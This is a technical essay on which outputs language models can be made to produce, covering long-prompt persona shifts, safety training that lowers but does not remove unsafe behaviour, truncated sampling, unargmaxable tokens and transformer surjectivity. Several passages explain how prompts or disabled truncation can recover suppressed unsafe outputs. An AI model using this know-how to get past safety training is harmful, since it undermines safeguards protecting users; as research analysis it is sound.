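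Wolf and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in an appendix, where they let the divergence after n sentences fall to β/n^η, with 0 ≤ η < 1. The total still grows without limit, so a long enough prompt still works, but it may need to be much longer. With η = 0.5, if the nth sentence contributes 5/√n nats, the prompt that needs seven sentences in the table would need about 17.

Bigelow and colleagues could also predict how many examples it would take for the persona to become more likely than not. They varied this number by adding vectors to the model's internal state that strengthened or weakened the persona, and the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.97. But they had chosen behaviours that they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. Their results therefore describe how the change happens when a prompt can cause it, but don't show how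 many behaviours can be elicited this way.

The same gradual shift appears in the probabilities of individual tokens. In a test from *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model writes text in a role, and the researchers then measure each token's probability under a system prompt that describes only a helpful assistant. The first tokens are very improbable, but over several dozen tokens the probabilities approach those under the original role prompt. The paper interprets this as the model moving from the assistant to the role as evidence for the role builds up.

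In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) studied what safety training does to the components. They fitted a Bayesian formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Instruction tuning lowered the starting weight of unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples in the prompt, the fitted weight still rose to nearly 1. The fit does not show that the model uses Bayes' rule, because three other formulas fitted about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models, their average errors were 0.160 to 0.168, compared with 0.163 for the Bayesian formula. Arora and colleagues conclude only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with the models' behaviour.

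They also trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five known sources, then fine-tuned them on one source to suppress the other four. A little fine-tuning mostly changed the starting weights on the sources, so examples in the prompt could bring the suppressed ones back. With more fine-tuning, the models also became worse at predicting text from the suppressed sources. This decline took about the same amount of fine-tuning at every model size, whereas the starting weights changed much more slowly in larger models. In the mixture's terms, heavy fine-tuning can damage P₋ as well as reduce α. A prompt can then shift all the weight to P₋ and still not recover the original behaviour, even though the softmax gives every original output a positive probability.

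## Truncated sampling and the outputs it removes

A user who samples directly from the softmax could, with enough attempts, draw any token. Few systems sample that way. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, observe that people who generate text from language models almost always cut off the least likely tokens first. At each step, a rule chooses a set S of allowed tokens, gives all the others a probability of zero, and divides each allowed token's probability by the total for the set:

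P_S(v) = P(v) / Σ_{u in S} P(u) for v in S, and 0 otherwise

The network and its softmax stay the same, so the model distribution keeps its full support. The deployed distribution loses it.

### Four ways to choose the allowed tokens

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 3, the five-token example keeps A, B and C. Together they held 99.5% of the probability, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 barely changes them.

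Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, adds up token probabilities starting with the most probable token, stops as soon as the total exceeds p, and removes the remaining tokens. NVIDIA recommends p = 0.95 for people who run the DeepSeek-V3.2 model on their own hardware. At that setting, top-p sampling keeps A and B in the example and removes C, D and E, because A alone has a probability of 0.702 and A and B together have 0.960.

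*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p sampling, which keeps a token if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability. With a fraction of 0.01, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.702, or 0.00702, so min-p keeps C, at 0.035, and removes D, at 0.0047. Because ratios of probabilities depend only on gaps between logits, this setting removes every token more than 4.6 nats below the top one, including D, which is 5 nats below A.

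Hewitt, in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describes eta sampling, a rule from a 2022 paper with Christopher Manning and Percy Liang. It keeps every token whose probability exceeds

η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−H))

where ε is a small number that the user chooses and H is the entropy of the distribution, −Σ P(v) log P(v). Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and a uniform distribution over N tokens has an entropy of log N. With ε = 0.001, the second term matters only when H exceeds about 3.45 nats, the entropy of a uniform distribution over 32 tokens. The five-token distribution has an entropy of 0.74 nats, so the threshold is simply 0.001, and D survives.

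| Token | Model distribution | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Min-p, 0.01 | Eta, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.705 | 0.702 |
| B | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.269 | 0.259 | 0.258 |
| C | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| D | 0.0047 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0047 |
| E | 9.75 × 10^(−12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature can change these sets if the software applies it before truncating. Top-k still keeps the same tokens, because temperature doesn't change their order. At T = 2, top-p with p = 0.95 also keeps C, and min-p with 0.01 also keeps D, because doubling the temperature halves the gaps between logits. The same min-p setting keeps E at any temperature above about 5.4. If the software truncates first, changing the temperature can't restore a removed token.

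According to *FlashSampling* (2026), the widely used inference programs vLLM and FlashInfer apply top-k first and then apply top-p to the tokens that remain. This can cut more tokens than either rule would alone. With k = 3 and p = 0.962, top-k alone would keep C, and so would top-p alone, because the combined probability of A and B is just under 0.962. But after top-k removes D and E, rescaling raises that combined probability to 0.965, so top-p cuts C.

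### From tokens to whole outputs

The probability of an output is a product with one factor per token, so a single zero factor makes the output's probability zero. If the five logits stay the same at every step, the model distribution gives the output A, D, A a probability of about 1 in 430, but top-p sampling with p = 0.95 gives it a probability of zero.

Truncation removes little probability at any one step, but the losses compound. In the toy model, A and B together hold 96% of the probability at each step, so only about 1.7% of untruncated 100-token samples would contain nothing but As and Bs. The other 98.3% would contain at least one token that top-p cuts. Real models lose less probability at steps where one token is nearly certain, because there is little left to cut.

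With top-k sampling at k = 50 and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, at most 50^100 different 100-token strings can follow a given prompt. That is about 1 in 10^371 of all strings of that length.

A different prompt allows a different set of strings. A prompt that raises E's logit from −20 to 6 makes E rank first, so all four rules keep E. An output is technically reachable under truncated sampling if at least one permitted prompt keeps each of its tokens in the allowed set at the step where it is needed.

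The same text can also come from different tokens. Suppose E is the token for the whole word "undoubtedly" and C is the fragment "un". With k = 3, the model cannot produce E, but it can produce C, and if the other fragments survive truncation at the next steps, the user reads the same word. To remove a word, a truncation rule has to cut every token sequence that spells it. Someone who wants a set of instructions also rarely needs one exact wording, so even if one string has zero probability, the model may still convey its content in other words.

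### Why elicitation does not need full support

Top-p with p = 0.95 never cuts a token with a probability above 5%, because the tokens ranked above it total less than 95% and the rule keeps adding tokens until the total reaches p. The other rules also never cut a token above a certain probability: 1/(k + 1) for top-k, the chosen fraction for min-p, and ε for eta sampling.

An output cannot be more probable than its least probable token. So if a prompt gives an output a probability above 5% in the model distribution, every token in it has a probability above 5% at its step, and top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps them all. Rescaling then divides each token's probability by a number no greater than one, so the output ends up at least as likely as before. Truncation can therefore stop a user who repeats one prompt and waits for a rare output, but not one who has found a prompt that makes the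 output likely.

Truncation can help that user. Suppose a prompt raises E's logit to 9 and keeps it there, with the other logits unchanged. E then has a probability of 0.975, but a run of 100 Es has a probability of only about 8%, because each step has a 2.5% chance of producing a different token. Under top-p with p = 0.95, E is the only allowed token, so the run of 100 Es becomes certain. Hewitt found the same effect in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. When a text began with "Donald", top-p with p = 0.95 cut every continuation except "Trump".

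When told to repeat a text, an imaginary copy-only model outputs that text with probability 1 and everything else with probability 0. No prompt gives this model full support, but an instruction can elicit any text that fits in the prompt. The model that responds to every prompt with a harmful sentence 1 time in 1,000 has full support, but no prompt can steer it. Full support is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for some prompt to elicit a given output reliably.

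The proof that every output has positive probability still matters for outputs between these extremes. Under plain sampling, an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would probably appear within 30,000 independent attempts. Truncation might make it slightly more likely, if all its tokens survive, or impossible, if one of them does not. The probability of the whole output doesn't determine which happens. A text of ten tokens with a probability of 0.4 each is about as rare as a text of nine near-certain tokens and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but top-p with p = 0.95 keeps the first text and usually removes the second.

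### Texts that never end

Truncation can also remove the end-of-sequence token. Suppose D is that token in the five-token example. Plain sampling then produces texts that average about 211 tokens, and every text eventually ends. Top-k with k = 3 removes D at every step, so no text ends unless the software imposes a maximum length.

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) call a model consistent if sampling from its full distribution produces endless text with probability zero, and a decoding rule incomplete if it always leaves out at least one token. They prove that some consistent neural network produces endless text with probability 1 under any incomplete rule that considers only the most likely tokens.

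The proof constructs such a model from a small recurrent network. Ordinary tokens always have positive logits and the end token always has a negative one, so the end token always ranks last. No entry of the network's hidden vector exceeds 1 in absolute value, which keeps the end token's probability above some fixed positive number ξ. Under plain sampling, the chance that a text has not ended after t steps is therefore at most (1 − ξ)^t, which shrinks to zero. But top-k sampling excludes the last-ranked token unless k equals the vocabulary size, and top-p sampling excludes it whenever its probability is below 1 − p. The last-ranked of V tokens has a probability of at most 1/V, so with a vocabulary of 100,000, top-p always excludes the end token if p is below 0.99999.

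The theorem shows only that such a model exists. To see whether trained models behave this way, Welleck and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network on Wikipedia text and gave them ten-token openings. They then counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text.

| Decoding rule | Simple recurrent network | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|
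| Plain sampling | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Greedy decoding | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Top-p, p = 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Top-p, p = 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The rates for top-k and top-p are tiny, even though these settings are far more restrictive than p = 0.95. Some of the long texts might have ended eventually. When the researchers changed top-p so that it could never cut the end token, which guarantees that every text ends, 0.04% of the simple network's texts still reached the limit at p = 0.2. Greedy decoding, which is top-k with k = 1, gives much stronger evidence. With it, a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters failed to stop within 500 tokens on 38% of openings, but the researchers did not report top-k or top-p rates for this model.

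The simpler of the two repairs changes the sampling rule to include the end token in the allowed set at every step, for both top-k and top-p. Rescaling the probabilities of the allowed tokens can only raise the end token's probability, so if texts are guaranteed to end under the model distribution, they are also guaranteed to end under the deployed distribution.

The other repair changes the model's output layer. It makes the probability of not stopping at a given step a product of one factor per step so far, each at most 1 − ε, so the end token's probability keeps rising. With ε = 0.001, that probability must pass one half within about 700 steps. The end token is then the most likely token, and even greedy decoding picks it. With ε = 0.0001, this may take up to about 7,000 steps, which explains why a few texts still reached the 1,500-token limit in tests at that setting.

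This repair stopped GPT-2 from generating endless text but made it worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

Newer models can still get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open models that reason at length before answering. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model that generated its training examples looped in 4%. Looping became rarer at higher temperatures. The researchers attribute the loops mainly to errors in what the smaller model learned: where it cannot identify the next useful step, it spreads probability over many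 candidates, and an easy repetition is the most probable. Always allowing the end token would not prevent these loops, because greedy decoding would still pick the repetition.

### What the tail contains

The low-probability tokens that truncation removes make up the tail of the distribution. Hewitt compares the tail to smoothing, a technique from older language models that predicted each word by counting which words had followed the previous few in a body of text. Such a model gives zero probability to any sequence that it has not seen, and its loss is infinite when one turns up. Developers avoided this by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution, for example

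P_smoothed(v) = 0.99 × P_count(v) + 0.01/V

Neural networks have no explicit smoothing term, but Hewitt argues that the cross-entropy loss has a similar effect because it heavily penalises near-zero probabilities. Large models are also usually trained on each piece of text only once, which keeps them from learning exactly which tokens never follow which. On this account, the model distribution is a mixture of the true distribution, which gives some tokens zero probability, and a nearly uniform distribution, which truncation is meant to remove.

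Even a small uniform part can ruin long texts. In the formula above, it supplies only 1% of draws, but 63% of 100-token texts would contain at least one such draw. An arbitrary token also leaves the model with a context unlike anything in its training data, which makes its next predictions worse.

If Hewitt is right, a language model gives many outputs positive probability only because of smoothing, so the fact that their probability is positive carries no information about what the model has learned. After a question about the weather, this may be true of both the first token of a chemical recipe and a stray punctuation mark. But removing the smoothing would not remove harmful text in general. People write harmful things, so in some contexts harmful text has positive probability in the true distribution, and a perfect truncation rule would keep it.

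### When a threshold removes only errors

Finlayson and colleagues prove that if a model gives every token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability, then keeping only tokens with model probability above 1 − e^(−δ) removes every token whose true probability is zero. When a token has zero true probability, the other tokens' true probabilities add up to one. The model therefore gives those other tokens at least e^(−δ) in total, which leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for the impossible token.

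For a threshold of 0.001, the guarantee holds only if the model gives every token at least 99.9% of its true probability, and for a threshold of 5%, at least 95%. No one can check this directly because the true distribution is unknown. Finlayson and colleagues note that it is not entirely clear what a true distribution of language would be, and they use the distribution behind text on the internet as a stand-in. The theorem shows why thresholds can work, but not that any particular setting of top-p or min-p is safe.

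A threshold also cannot remove a bad token and keep a good one to which the model gives a lower probability. Finlayson and colleagues get around this by using a known source of error, the softmax bottleneck. The GPT-2 models in their experiments have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but hidden vectors of only 768 to 1,600 entries, depending on the model's size, so the model cannot set all 50,000 logits independently. A table of the model's log-probabilities, with a row for each token and a column for each context, has a rank of at most d + 1, where d is the length of the hidden vector. (The rank is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding.) The table of true log-probabilities could have a rank as high as the size of the vocabulary, in which case the model must get some probabilities wrong.

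These errors follow a pattern. If training has found the hidden vector with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, changing the vector slightly in any direction cannot reduce the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ_v P(v) × w_v = Σ_v P*(v) × w_v

where w_v is the output vector of token v. The model can be wrong about individual tokens, but the average output vector must be right. We can then ask whether any distribution with a zero for a given token would satisfy the equation. If none does, the token's true probability is positive.

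Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with three tokens whose output vectors are single numbers: 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. The model gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The researchers assume that no token's true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's figure. That assumption alone gives a safe threshold of 1 − 1/1.9, or 0.47, which only the 0.50 token passes. When the equation is added, the 0.17 token passes too. With a true probability of zero for that token, the average could be right only if the 0.33 token had a true probability of 0.78, which is more than 1.9 times the model's figure. The 0.33 token still fails, although the model gives it nearly twice the probability of the 0.17 token, because true probabilities of 0, 0.70 and 0.30 would satisfy both the equation and the limit.

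In a pilot study on GPT-2, human raters compared texts from this method, combined with eta sampling, with texts from eta sampling alone. They preferred the new method 43% to 38% at one setting and 48% to 47% at a stricter one, with ties making up the rest. When truncation was strict, the new method also scored higher at all four model sizes on an automatic comparison of generated text with human text, but no rule was best at every size in the main comparison. The full calculation took more than a minute per token, so the researchers used an approximation that takes about a second. The results support the idea that the bottleneck causes some errors in the tail, but the method needs a lot of computation for a small gain.

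### Plausible tokens that truncation removes

Thresholds also remove reasonable tokens. After "My name" at the start of a document, GPT-2 gives "is" more than 95% of the probability, so top-p with p = 0.95 cuts "was", "'s" and the comma. Hewitt points out that in a vocabulary of 50,000, a token with a 4% probability is about 2,000 times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. Smoothing is a poor explanation for a probability that high. A fixed probability threshold cuts reasonable tokens after a word like "The", where thousands of continuations are reasonable and each has a low probability. Eta sampling lowers its threshold in such cases. Human raters judged its continuations of long documents more plausible than those of top-p, though they preferred the real documents to both.

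Truncation can matter more in a factual answer than in a story, because a factual answer can depend on one rare name. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes truncating at a steep drop in the sorted logits. The paper lists questions about obscure subjects among its limitations, because the correct token can have a probability as low as the noise around it, and aggressive truncation by any method may then remove it. A tester who samples with truncation can therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, harmful or otherwise, when the decoding rule has removed the token that would reveal it.

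The choice of rule matters most at high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that ends with "dispersion of". The model gives "light" a 98.3% probability of being the next word at T = 1, but only 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p keeps "water" and "moisture" along with "light" and "sunlight", whereas min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

Nguyen and colleagues report that min-p improves both quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. They tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. At T = 1.5, the model scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At T = 0.7, it scored slightly higher with top-p (36.1%) than with min-p (35.2%).

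Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p and found no general advantage. The original report had left out a third of the human ratings, which were for plain sampling. They included those ratings and ran 12 comparisons on the settings meant to produce more varied text. Min-p was significantly better in only one of the 12 after they corrected for the number of tests. They also ran the mathematics benchmark on nine models, in versions before and after instruction tuning, at 31 temperatures. When each rule had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p did about as well as the others. With a different prompt format, it did better than the others for two of 12 models.

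The two papers partly address different questions. Nguyen and colleagues compare rules at a given temperature, but rules that differ widely at T = 1.5 can still perform equally well when each uses its best temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that there is weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures, but add that all the rules perform worse there than at ordinary ones. The evidence gives little reason to prefer min-p to someone who can choose the best setting, though min-p does remove many unlikely tokens that top-p would let through when the temperature has to be high.

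### Sampling masks in training

Truncation also affects reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own sampled outputs. Developers usually reuse each batch of outputs for several updates, so the model being trained comes to differ slightly from the one that generated the batch. To correct for this, they weight each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one.

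Truncation distorts that ratio. Suppose the old model sampled A with top-p at p = 0.95. The recorded probability of A is 0.731, but an untruncated softmax gives it 0.702. The ratio is therefore 0.96 even if the weights have not changed, and the product over 100 such tokens is 0.017. The current model also gives positive probability to tokens that the old one could not have sampled.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes a solution called Keep Sampling Mask. It records which tokens top-p or top-k allowed at each step and applies the same mask to the current model during the update. Both probabilities for A are then 0.731, and the ratio is 1. DeepSeek kept truncation in training because it prevents the model from learning from extremely improbable tokens, and found that top-p with the recorded mask helped the model keep to one language. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes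 the same solution, but its experiments use a simpler one, switching truncation off while the model generates its training outputs.

In *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) also truncate, but because the fast software that generates outputs and the more precise software that updates the weights compute slightly different logits from the same weights. If no logit differs by more than a small amount e, the two log-probabilities of a token with probability p differ by at most about 2e(1 − p), which is close to zero for a nearly certain token and close to 2e for a token in the tail. The errors are also biased toward overestimates, because a rare token is more likely to be sampled when the fast software overestimates its probability.

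Li and colleagues therefore apply min-p inside the training objective with a fraction of e^(−13), which cuts tokens whose log-probability is more than 13 nats below the top token's. In the five-token example, this would cut only E. They warn that a fraction as high as 0.01 could exclude valid reasoning steps. In mathematics training on a 14-billion-parameter model, the run without any correction collapsed early, while the runs with pruning stayed stable. The best combination of pruning and another correction beat the uncorrected run's highest score by 27%. When their code uses low-precision numbers, it gives cut tokens a logit of −50 because minus infinity can cause errors. These tokens therefore keep a positive probability in training, but it is too small to matter.

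A mask also limits what reinforcement learning can change. The gradient on an unsampled token's logit is proportional to the token's probability, which is zero in the update for a masked token, so its logit can shift only as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network. If developers use such masks in safety training, the updates do not directly lower the logits of harmful tokens that are already masked. Anyone who downloads the model and turns truncation off will sample from a distribution whose tail this stage of training adjusted only indirectly.

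## Greedy decoding: which outputs an input can make most likely

Greedy decoding is the strictest form of truncation because it keeps only the most probable token at each step, so each prompt has exactly one output. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that greedy decoding is still widely used and commonly available in standard language model interfaces. Full support gives token E in the five-token example a positive probability after every prompt, but greedy decoding outputs E only if its logit is higher than those of A, B, C and D, and it is possible that no prompt makes this happen.

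Ranking first also matters for sampling. If a text has a probability above one half after some prompt, each of its tokens must have a probability above one half at its step, so greedy decoding would produce the same text. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) therefore point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that if no input makes greedy decoding produce a text, no sampling rule can produce it more than half the time. However, greedy decoding can produce texts that sampling almost never would. If each token of a 100-token text ranks first with a probability of 0.3, greedy decoding is certain to produce the text, but plain sampling would produce it about 5 times in 10^53.

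### Tokens that can never rank first

The logit of token v is h · w_v, the dot product of the hidden vector and the token's output vector. A prompt can change h but not the output vectors. Now suppose that one token's output vector is a weighted average of the others:

w_v = Σ_u a_u × w_u, where no a_u is negative and they add up to 1

Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives

h · w_v = Σ_u a_u × (h · w_u)

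The token's logit is therefore the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so for any prompt, some other token has a logit at least as high.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A token whose output vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors can never rank first, and researchers call such a token unargmaxable.

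For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and five tokens. The outer tokens are "east" at (2, 0), "north" at (0, 2), "west" at (−2, 0) and "south" at (0, −2). The inner token, "here", is at (0.5, 0.5), which is 3/8 of "east" plus 3/8 of "north" plus 1/8 of "west" plus 1/8 of "south". The table shows the logits for several hidden vectors.

| h | east | north | west | south | here | Probability of "here" |
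|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| (0.27, 0.27) | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.54 | 0.27 | 0.222 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.148 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0.153 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6 | −6 | −6 | 3 | 0.024 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.024 |

Except at (0, 0), where all five tokens tie, another token is always more likely than "here". Even a vector that points in the same direction as "here", such as (3, 3), makes "east" and "north" more likely. The probability of "here" peaks at about 22%, at roughly (0.27, 0.27). Plain sampling could therefore produce it often, but greedy decoding would never choose it. Long runs of "here" are unlikely even under sampling, since the probability of ten in a row is at most 3 in 10 million after any prompt. If we moved "here" outside the hull, to (1.5, 1.5), its logit at h = (3, 3) would be 9, and its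 probability would be 91%.

Some models also add a fixed number, called a bias term, to each token's logit. A bias of 1 for "here" would make it the most likely token at (0, 0), with a probability of 40%, but at (3, 3) its logit of 4 would still be below the top logit of 6. A bias can also keep an outer token from ranking first unless h is longer than the network can make it.

### Searches in real models

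Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved the convex-hull result and looked for inner words in small recurrent networks they had trained on Wikipedia text. In their example, "the United States of America", the last word is easy to predict, but a model whose vector for "America" lay inside the hull could not give it a high probability.

Finding the exact hull was too slow in more than about ten dimensions, so the researchers used an approximate test. In a standard network with 50-dimensional vectors, it classified 6,155 words as inner. They recorded the highest probability that each word reached anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 highest values in each group. The average was 0.004% for inner words and 44% for the others. With 200 dimensions, the test classified only 2,064 words as inner, and the averages were 0.1% and 99%. The counts are rough because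 the researchers tuned the test until it classified at least 1,000 words as inner. The gap in probabilities is stronger evidence that the test found words whose probability is limited.

The effect on overall quality was small. When Demeter and colleagues combined one of their networks with a model that counts three-word sequences, perplexity on new text fell from 646 to 307 for the inner words, but only from 67.4 to 67.0 for the whole text.

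Larger models have more dimensions, so a token's output vector has more directions in which it can extend beyond the others. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact test and applied it to 150 public models. For each token, a fast search starts with h equal to the token's own output vector. If another token ranks first, the search reflects h across the boundary where the two tokens tie and tries again. If this fails 2,500 times, a slower program checks whether any h within a wide range satisfies all the inequalities that would put the token first.

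Grivas and colleagues found unargmaxable tokens in 13 models, all translation models from one collection of 32. None of the seven language models they tested, including GPT-2, had any. All 13 affected models use bias terms, but so do 126 translation models in which they found no such tokens, so bias terms alone do not explain the result. The affected models had between 1 and 184 of these tokens each. Most were single characters or garbled fragments, and two were word stems: "erecti" and most of the Russian word for "preliminary". The translation models could spell the same words with other tokens. Grivas and colleagues concluded that unargmaxable tokens are rare and unlikely to affect translation quality. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running their code on two more transformers and finding no such token.

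*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) tested newer models and found many more tokens that no input can make most likely than the earlier check did. It tested the models before and after quantization, which saves memory by rounding a model's weights to fewer bits. Rounding can make two similar output vectors identical, so their tokens always tie and neither can rank strictly first. The table gives the counts for one 8-bit rounding scheme.

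| Model | Tokens that cannot rank first, before rounding | Added by 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 264 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 287 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | up to 1,401 | 834 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,233 | 0 |

1,401 is an upper limit, because most of those tokens belong to a tight cluster whose status is hard to determine. These tokens rarely appeared in training, so their vectors stayed short and close together. In the two Llama models, most of the lost tokens are reserved markers that ordinary text never contains. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 550 of the 834 lost tokens are Thai. Whether a user encounters this depends on the software, because some formats round the output vectors and others keep them at 16 bits.

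The losses rarely matter for ordinary text. Across 32 million positions in Wikipedia articles, no token lost to 8-bit rounding was the correct next token, because the tokenizer encodes the same strings with other tokens. But rounding GPT-2 to 3 bits made some of its digits indistinguishable. At 52 positions in a sample of 400 documents, the original model ranked the correct digit first, but the rounded model could never rank that digit first. Pappalardo notes that a lost token keeps a nonzero probability, so sampling can still produce it.

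An outsider may be able to identify these tokens without the model's weights, using the probabilities that a commercial service returns. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how, and suggests that users could exploit the tokens to provoke unexpected behaviour.

### Can the network produce the right hidden vector?

A token outside the hull of the others ranks first for some h, but the network may never produce that h. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that the blocks of a transformer are surjective, meaning that some input vector produces any given output vector.

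Each block contains two steps of the form

g(x) = x + f(N(x))

where N is a normalisation and f is either attention or a small network that processes each position separately. The step adds its own input x back at the end, which engineers call a residual connection. Normalisation limits the length of N(x), and f is continuous, so f(N(x)) is never longer than some number M. The step can therefore move x by at most M, however long x is.

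To show that some x gives a chosen target y, define

F(x) = y − f(N(x))

F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M, where ‖y‖ is the length of y, so F maps every point of a ball around the origin with a slightly larger radius to a point in the same ball. F is also continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there is at least one point x* in the ball with F(x*) = x*. Then x* = y − f(N(x*)), and adding f(N(x*)) to both sides gives g(x*) = y.

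The function g(x) = x − 3 tanh(x) shows why this works in one dimension. The second term never shifts x by more than 3, so g(x) goes to −∞ and +∞ as x does. Since g is continuous, it takes every real value. It can take the same value more than once. For example, g(x) = 0 at x = 0 and at about x = ±2.98.

The same proof works for a whole sequence of vectors. If each step can produce any output, a chain of steps can too. Therefore, for any sequence of vectors, some input sequence makes a transformer's last block output it. The proof requires only that f be continuous, so it applies to a safety-trained network as much as to an untrained one. It does depend on the residual connection, and Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that attention without that connection is not surjective for a substantial share of possible weights.

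Full support keeps the probability of every token above zero, whatever the hidden vector. Surjectivity lets someone who controls the input vectors choose the hidden vector, and so bring the probability of a suitable token i as close to 1 as they wish. To do this, they set the hidden vector to λw_i, a multiple of the token's own output vector. If w_i · w_i is greater than w_i · w_j for every other token j, the probability of token i approaches 1 as λ grows. In the two-dimensional example, "east" meets this condition, but "here" does not, because its dot product with itself is 0.5 and its dot product with "east" is 1.

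This calculation leaves out the normalisation that most language models apply after the last block, which keeps λ from growing without limit. If the normalisation is RMSNorm with no zero scale factors, h can still point in any direction. Without bias terms in the logits, every token outside the hull of the others can then rank first for some input vectors, though its probability may stay well below 1. Layer normalisation subtracts the average, which excludes some directions, so some of those tokens may never rank first.

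### Recovering inputs for news sentences

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the idea on GPT-2 with 45 target texts. Twenty were sentences of 7 to 37 words from New York Times articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2 was trained. The other 25 were random strings, one for each even length from 2 to 50.

They searched for one input vector at a time, starting from a vector of zeros and taking 200 steps of gradient descent. Each step adjusts the vector slightly to bring the network's result at that position closer to the target. They then kept the first vector fixed and searched for the second. The method found inputs for all 45 texts and took about ten seconds per token.

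Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, in copyright disputes, a model's ability to reproduce a sentence is weak evidence that the sentence was in its training data if someone chose the input by an unusual method. People sometimes rely on such evidence, but GPT-2 reproduced sentences that did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

The experiment is less informative about what a user can elicit. It used a separate input vector for every output token, each with at least 768 adjustable numbers, so the input had ample room to encode the whole sentence. GPT-2 also never continued from its own output, which it does in normal use.

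### Users supply tokens, not vectors

Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems assume direct control of the input vectors, which users of a typical chatbot do not have. A user types text, and the model looks up a fixed input vector for each token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 of these vectors, in a space with at least 768 dimensions, and the point x* from the fixed-point theorem will almost never be one of them. People who download a model and run it themselves can insert any vectors they like.

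Surjectivity fails when the inputs are real tokens. Each block moves a vector by a limited distance, so the whole network moves it by at most some distance C. The resulting vector at the last position therefore lies within C of the last token's input vector, which includes any adjustment for position. A finite context window allows only finitely many such input vectors, so the network cannot produce vectors outside a bounded region.

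Even within this region, prompts reach only isolated points. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, in standard transformers, different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last position. This mapping is therefore one-to-one, but it is not surjective, because prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary and cannot cover a continuous space.

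But for a user who wants a particular token, any vector in the region where that token ranks first is enough, and every token outside the hull has such a region. The theorems do not show whether a token prompt can produce a vector in that region, so researchers have to test this by searching over prompts.

### When the model continues from its own output

The user also has less control over the output when a model generates more than one token. In a simplified version of this process, the user chooses any number of input vectors, and the network produces a vector b₁, then takes b₁ as its next input and produces b₂. Jiang and Haghtalab's Theorem B.3 states that the map from the user's input to the pair (b₁, b₂) is never surjective, whatever the weights and the length of the prompt.

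The proof uses the same limit C on how far a transformer can move a vector. Since b₁ is the input at the new position, b₂ must satisfy

‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C

A pair in which b₁ is zero and b₂ is longer than C is therefore impossible. The user could overcome the limit at the first step by choosing a suitable starting vector, but at the second step b₁ has already fixed the starting vector.

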